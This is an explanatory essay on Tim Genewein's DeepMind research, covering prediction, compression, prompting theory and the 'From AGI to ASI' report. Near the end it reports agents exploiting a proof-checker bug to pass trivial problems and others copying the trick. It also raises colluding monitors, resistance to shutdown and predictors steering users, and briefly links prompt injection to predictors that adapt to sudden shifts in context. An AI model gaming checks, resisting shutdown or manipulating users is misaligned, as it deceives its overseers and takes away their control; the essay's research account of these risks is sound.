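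The severity of the problem depends on the feedback. Ortega and colleagues expect delusions to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and delusions do not arise at all when the expert knew nothing extra. An agent that writes code and runs it should therefore recover from a wrong guess sooner than one that builds a long plan on untested assumptions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results, also avoids the error because it treats actions as choices rather than data. Language models with such training should be less prone to delusions than models trained only to imitate, but the paper includes no experiments on language models to show by how much.

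### A second reading of the KL cost

In Tübingen, Genewein had used the KL divergence to penalize an agent for departing from its habit. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract the same term from the reward to keep an agent's behaviour close to a reference. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that an agent trained this way acts as if an opponent could alter its rewards after it had chosen the probabilities of its actions. They extend a 2014 result by Ortega and Lee for single decisions to sequences of decisions and to other measures of divergence.

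For the KL divergence, the opponent's worst change is to lower the reward of each action by

(1/β) log [p(a) / p₀(a)]

where p₀ is the habit and p the agent's chosen behaviour. The opponent thus penalizes the actions that the agent has made more likely and improves the others. The laptop customer from the 2015 paper shows what this means. The three recommendations were worth 3, 2.2 and 1.6 utils. At β = 1, the opponent takes 0.57 utils from the first and adds 0.23 to the second and 0.83 to the third. All three are then worth 2.43 utils, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing its choice. This is also exactly the expected utility of 2.58 minus the information cost of 0.15.

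The agent is guaranteed at least 2.43 utils on average against any change from a set whose size depends on β. At β = 5 the guarantee rises to 2.78 utils, but against a weaker opponent, which can take only 0.22 from the best recommendation. A low β therefore describes an agent that hedges heavily because it doesn't trust its estimates of the rewards, which could be useful when those estimates come from imperfect data, such as people's stated preferences.

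This reading avoids the main objection to the Tübingen theory, that the KL divergence may not measure the effort of thinking. The guarantee is a mathematical result that holds however much effort thinking takes. But it protects the agent only against the changes in the set, and the designer still has to decide whether those resemble the likely errors in the reward estimates.

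## Prediction, compression and superintelligence at DeepMind since 2022

Ortega is no longer a co-author on Genewein's main papers from 2023 onwards. Delétang and Grau-Moya remained co-authors, and Anian Ruoss, Joel Veness, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter became regular ones. Hutter had supervised Shane Legg's doctorate and developed a theory of the most intelligent agent mathematically possible, which influenced many of the problems the group chose. Legg joined the group as a co-author on a paper in 2022 and a report about superintelligence in 2026. The author note to *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from 19 November, lists Genewein as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

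### Sources that switch without warning

The coins in the 2019 paper kept the same bias for a whole sequence. For *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein, Delétang and colleagues used sources that switch at hidden moments, the way a text can change topic without warning.

Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times and then tails 4 times. A predictor that assumes the coin's bias never changes gives heads a probability of 81% (21/26) on the next toss. But a change in bias after the twentieth toss makes these results about 2,500 times more likely than a single bias does. Even a predictor that gave this change only a 1% chance beforehand should now give it a 96% chance, and put heads at about 19%.

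In practice, the switch could have come anywhere, and there could have been several, so there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 tosses into segments. Researchers in data compression had found algorithms that quickly average over huge numbers of these divisions, and each algorithm is exactly optimal if the switches follow the pattern it assumes. Genewein and colleagues compared these algorithms with trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory of fixed size from step to step, and trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Both kinds of network came close to the optimum and behaved as if they were inferring the switching points as well as the bias in each segment.

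This skill may make models vulnerable to prompt injection. A model trained on data whose source can change at any moment may treat a sudden instruction in the middle of a web page as the start of a new context, and follow it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that this weakness may be a necessary property of optimal predictors trained on switching data. Newer models resist prompt injection better, but it is unclear whether this improvement will continue.

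### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A computer can store a sequence compactly by giving short codes to likely items and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for an item of probability p has a length of

−log₂ p bits

An item with a probability of one half therefore takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Arithmetic coding can encode a whole file to within a couple of bits of the ideal total, and the receiver decodes it by running the same predictor. The penalty used to train the coin-forecasting networks is this ideal code length in different units, so training a network to predict also trains it to compress.

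In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress data. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for the program gzip. Although Chinchilla had been trained mainly on text, it compressed fragments of photographs to 43.4%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

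These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode the data. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Minimum description length counts the model as part of the message, which makes the total about 140 times the size of the original text. The experiment is better evidence about prediction, because it shows that a model trained on text can pick up regularities in images and sound from its input.

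A Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, compressed that text to 17.7% of its original size, counting the network's weights, but it made images and sound larger. In 2024 David Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss, Veness and Genewein trained similarly small networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio. Their best result on unfamiliar audio was 49% of the original size, again counting the weights, compared with 54% for FLAC.

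### Predicting anything a program can produce

An ideal predictor would recognize any pattern that a computer program could generate. Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program p whose output begins with the data x seen so far, and adds up their weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p in bits)

The probability that an item comes next is the share of this total from programs that produce it next. For a million alternating zeros and ones, a program that repeats "01" is very short, while a program that lists all the digits is about a million bits long. Nearly all the weight goes to short programs, so the predictor assigns a high probability to the alternation continuing. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the data.

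Meta-learning can approximate Solomonoff induction, which gives the best possible forecasts when the training tasks are random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on data generated by such programs. Larger networks did better, and what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), by Genewein, Grau-Moya and others, relates the pretraining of large models to universal compression with limited resources.

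*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) tested what networks can learn in practice. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained thousands of networks on tasks that need increasingly complex memory, then tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training. Ordinary Transformers failed on most of the harder tasks, while networks with an added stack or tape for storing symbols did better. The Transformers in these tests had no external memory, but language models have since gained one by learning to write out intermediate steps and run programs.

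In 2024 Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, with Genewein as last author, trained a Transformer to predict how the chess program Stockfish would evaluate positions from 10 million games. The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without searching ahead through possible moves. Later that year, another DeepMind group that included Ruoss found that adding search to a language model still improved its chess.

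### When a prompt is enough

Users usually adapt a language model by writing a prompt, but developers can also change its weights. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues worked out when a prompt is enough. In their theory, a prompt is extra data that updates the model's prior to a posterior. If the target is a single task covered in training, a long enough prompt can concentrate the posterior on that task, and the model then predicts as well as possible.

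A prompt can't do this for a substantially new task, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. It may also fail when the target is a mixture of familiar tasks. Suppose training covered coins of every bias, and the new coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that does so 80% of the time. After three heads in a row, the ideal forecast for another head is 79%. A model without a prompt forecasts 80%, which is close, but it does worse on other sequences because its forecasts still allow for every bias instead of only these two. A balanced prompt of three heads and three tails shifts the forecasts toward those for a fair coin, so after three more heads the model gives only a 64% chance of another. A one-sided prompt improves the forecasts for one of the coins but worsens them for the other.

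The researchers tested the theory on small networks trained with sequences of 100 tosses. They first adapted the networks to a single coin with a 20% chance of heads. The best prompt of six tosses fell short of the optimum, partly because an ideal predictor's forecast after six tosses can be 12.5% or 25%, but nothing in between. They then replaced the tosses with a "soft" prompt, six lists of numbers that no real toss could produce, which they tuned by training. This prompt reached the optimum, and performance fell only slightly on sequences four times as long as those used for tuning.

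Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make even untrained Transformers predict well, which the Bayesian theory doesn't explain. But no soft prompt could adapt a trained network optimally to the mixture of two coins, whereas changing the weights could. The set-up was simple enough for an exact comparison with the optimum. Applying the result to a large language model is harder, because nobody can write down its training distribution or say exactly which tasks would be new to it.

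Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues found in *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) that examples of a task can make surprisingly poor prompts. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the eight-toss sequences closest to that share have two heads, but they lead the ideal predictor to forecast a 30% chance of heads. A sequence with one head leads it to forecast exactly 20%. For real networks, Wenliang and colleagues could not reliably identify the best prompts even by exhaustive search.

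Examples also had limited value in LMAct, a benchmark that Ruoss, Genewein and others presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They gave language models up to 512 complete expert demonstrations before asking them to play tic-tac-toe, chess and Atari games, solve crosswords or control a simulated cheetah. The models rarely matched the expert, and extra demonstrations often made little difference. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

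### From AGI to ASI

Genewein was the first of 14 authors, and Legg the last, on the report *From AGI to ASI*, which appeared on 12 June 2026. The current text, revised on 11 November, names seven possible obstacles to progress, while an earlier Chinese summary, Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*, lists six. The obstacle missing from the summary concerns evaluation, and the current text cites incidents from after June when discussing it.

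Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do, which excludes systems such as AlphaGo that excel in only one field. At a minimum, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The limit to 2010 technology stops the experts from winning by building an ASI first.

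This is a demanding standard, but nobody could run the comparison. The group accepts that people might not recognize an ASI, especially if they gave it only ordinary tasks.

Beyond ASI lies Universal AI, the theoretical endpoint, which Hutter formalized as an agent called AIXI. It predicts with Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-term reward. AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007:

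score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simpler environments get more weight.

AIXI cannot run on any computer, but pretraining can be seen as a limited approximation of its universal prediction, and adding planning to a good enough predictor would follow AIXI's design. Genewein and colleagues see this as some reason to think today's methods could reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, though they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. Simple approximations of AIXI need explosively growing computing power for modest gains, and average success across all computable worlds may be a poor guide to success in the real one.

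### Four routes and what could block them

The report covers four routes from AGI to ASI, and progress on one could speed up the others. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Researchers could discover new kinds of algorithm, though these are nearly impossible to forecast. Large numbers of AGI systems could work together, as people do in companies and markets. AI systems could also improve AI by writing better code, by producing data for later models to learn from, or by specializing and using the resources this saves to grow further.

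The group estimates that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computation per dollar rises by a factor of 1.5, spending rises by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same work to a third. Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the group rounds down. Three years at tenfold growth would bring a thousandfold increase. That could let developers run a thousand times as many copies of a model, though it wouldn't make the model a thousand times more capable. A large enough group of human-level systems might then qualify as ASI even if no member were much smarter than a person. How much such groups gain from size, and on which problems, is an open question.

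Growth at this rate depends on money, chips, energy and data. High-quality text may run out this decade, although models can generate more data through simulations or by using extra computation on their answers. Training naively on a model's own output can make later models worse. The group expects data shortages to slow progress rather than stop it if data generation can keep pace with computing power.

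The philosopher David Thorstad had raised a broader objection before the report appeared. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that rapid self-improvement is implausible because good ideas become harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, citing an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI could do the work, however, tenfold yearly growth would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year. This reply covers only the thinking, since artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to build chips.

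Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful AI will change the economy slowly, because organizations take decades to adapt. ASI could still arrive quickly if they are right, so their objection applies more to the report's suggestion that AI could bring a rapid series of transformations in society.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, proposed the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw data. The group suggests that a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The November text cites several of that autumn's AI results in mathematics, including OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but it classes new theorems as mostly exploration within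 concepts that people supplied. In the group's view, then, such proofs can't settle whether models can form fundamentally new concepts. Training a model only on writing from before a major discovery would be a more direct test.

### What the report says about safety

The seventh obstacle is that systems better than their examiners are difficult to check. An AI under strong pressure to raise a score may find a fault in the test instead of solving the problem. In a September 2026 study by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, with Genewein as third author, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think the objectors could have contained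 the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. The result is hopeful, but it comes from a single case study, and agents that monitor each other could also collude.

To concentrate on technology, Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers will solve AI safety and alignment well enough. They call this a working assumption and warn against underestimating the problem. The assumption limits how far their forecasts can be used to judge danger, since an unsafe system could cause a disaster or make developers stop. They do list deliberate slowdown through regulation, accidents or public backlash as an obstacle, but think economic and military competition could override it.

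They also discuss why systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being switched off. They describe resistance to being switched off as a technical problem with known theoretical solutions, citing the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* by Nate Soares and colleagues. This is too generous, because Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. The report does add that turning such theory into guarantees for the largest models is still an open challenge. A system that only answers questions would not be automatically safe either. If its goal is to make accurate predictions, it has a reason to steer people towards questions with predictable answers.

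The group thinks progress would stop exactly at human level only if several obstacles proved insurmountable at once. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. Self-improvement could make the transition to ASI much faster. They say ASI within the next decade or two is hard to dismiss.

Genewein was the sole author of the November essay on the subject, which appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind launched the institute in September as a venue for essays on AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The essay covers the same four routes and "cognitive industrialization", the large-scale construction of infrastructure for automated mental work. According to the report, this could happen even if the best models stopped improving,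 because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein introduces the period after AGI as a former subject of philosophical speculation that is now a matter for experiments and governance.
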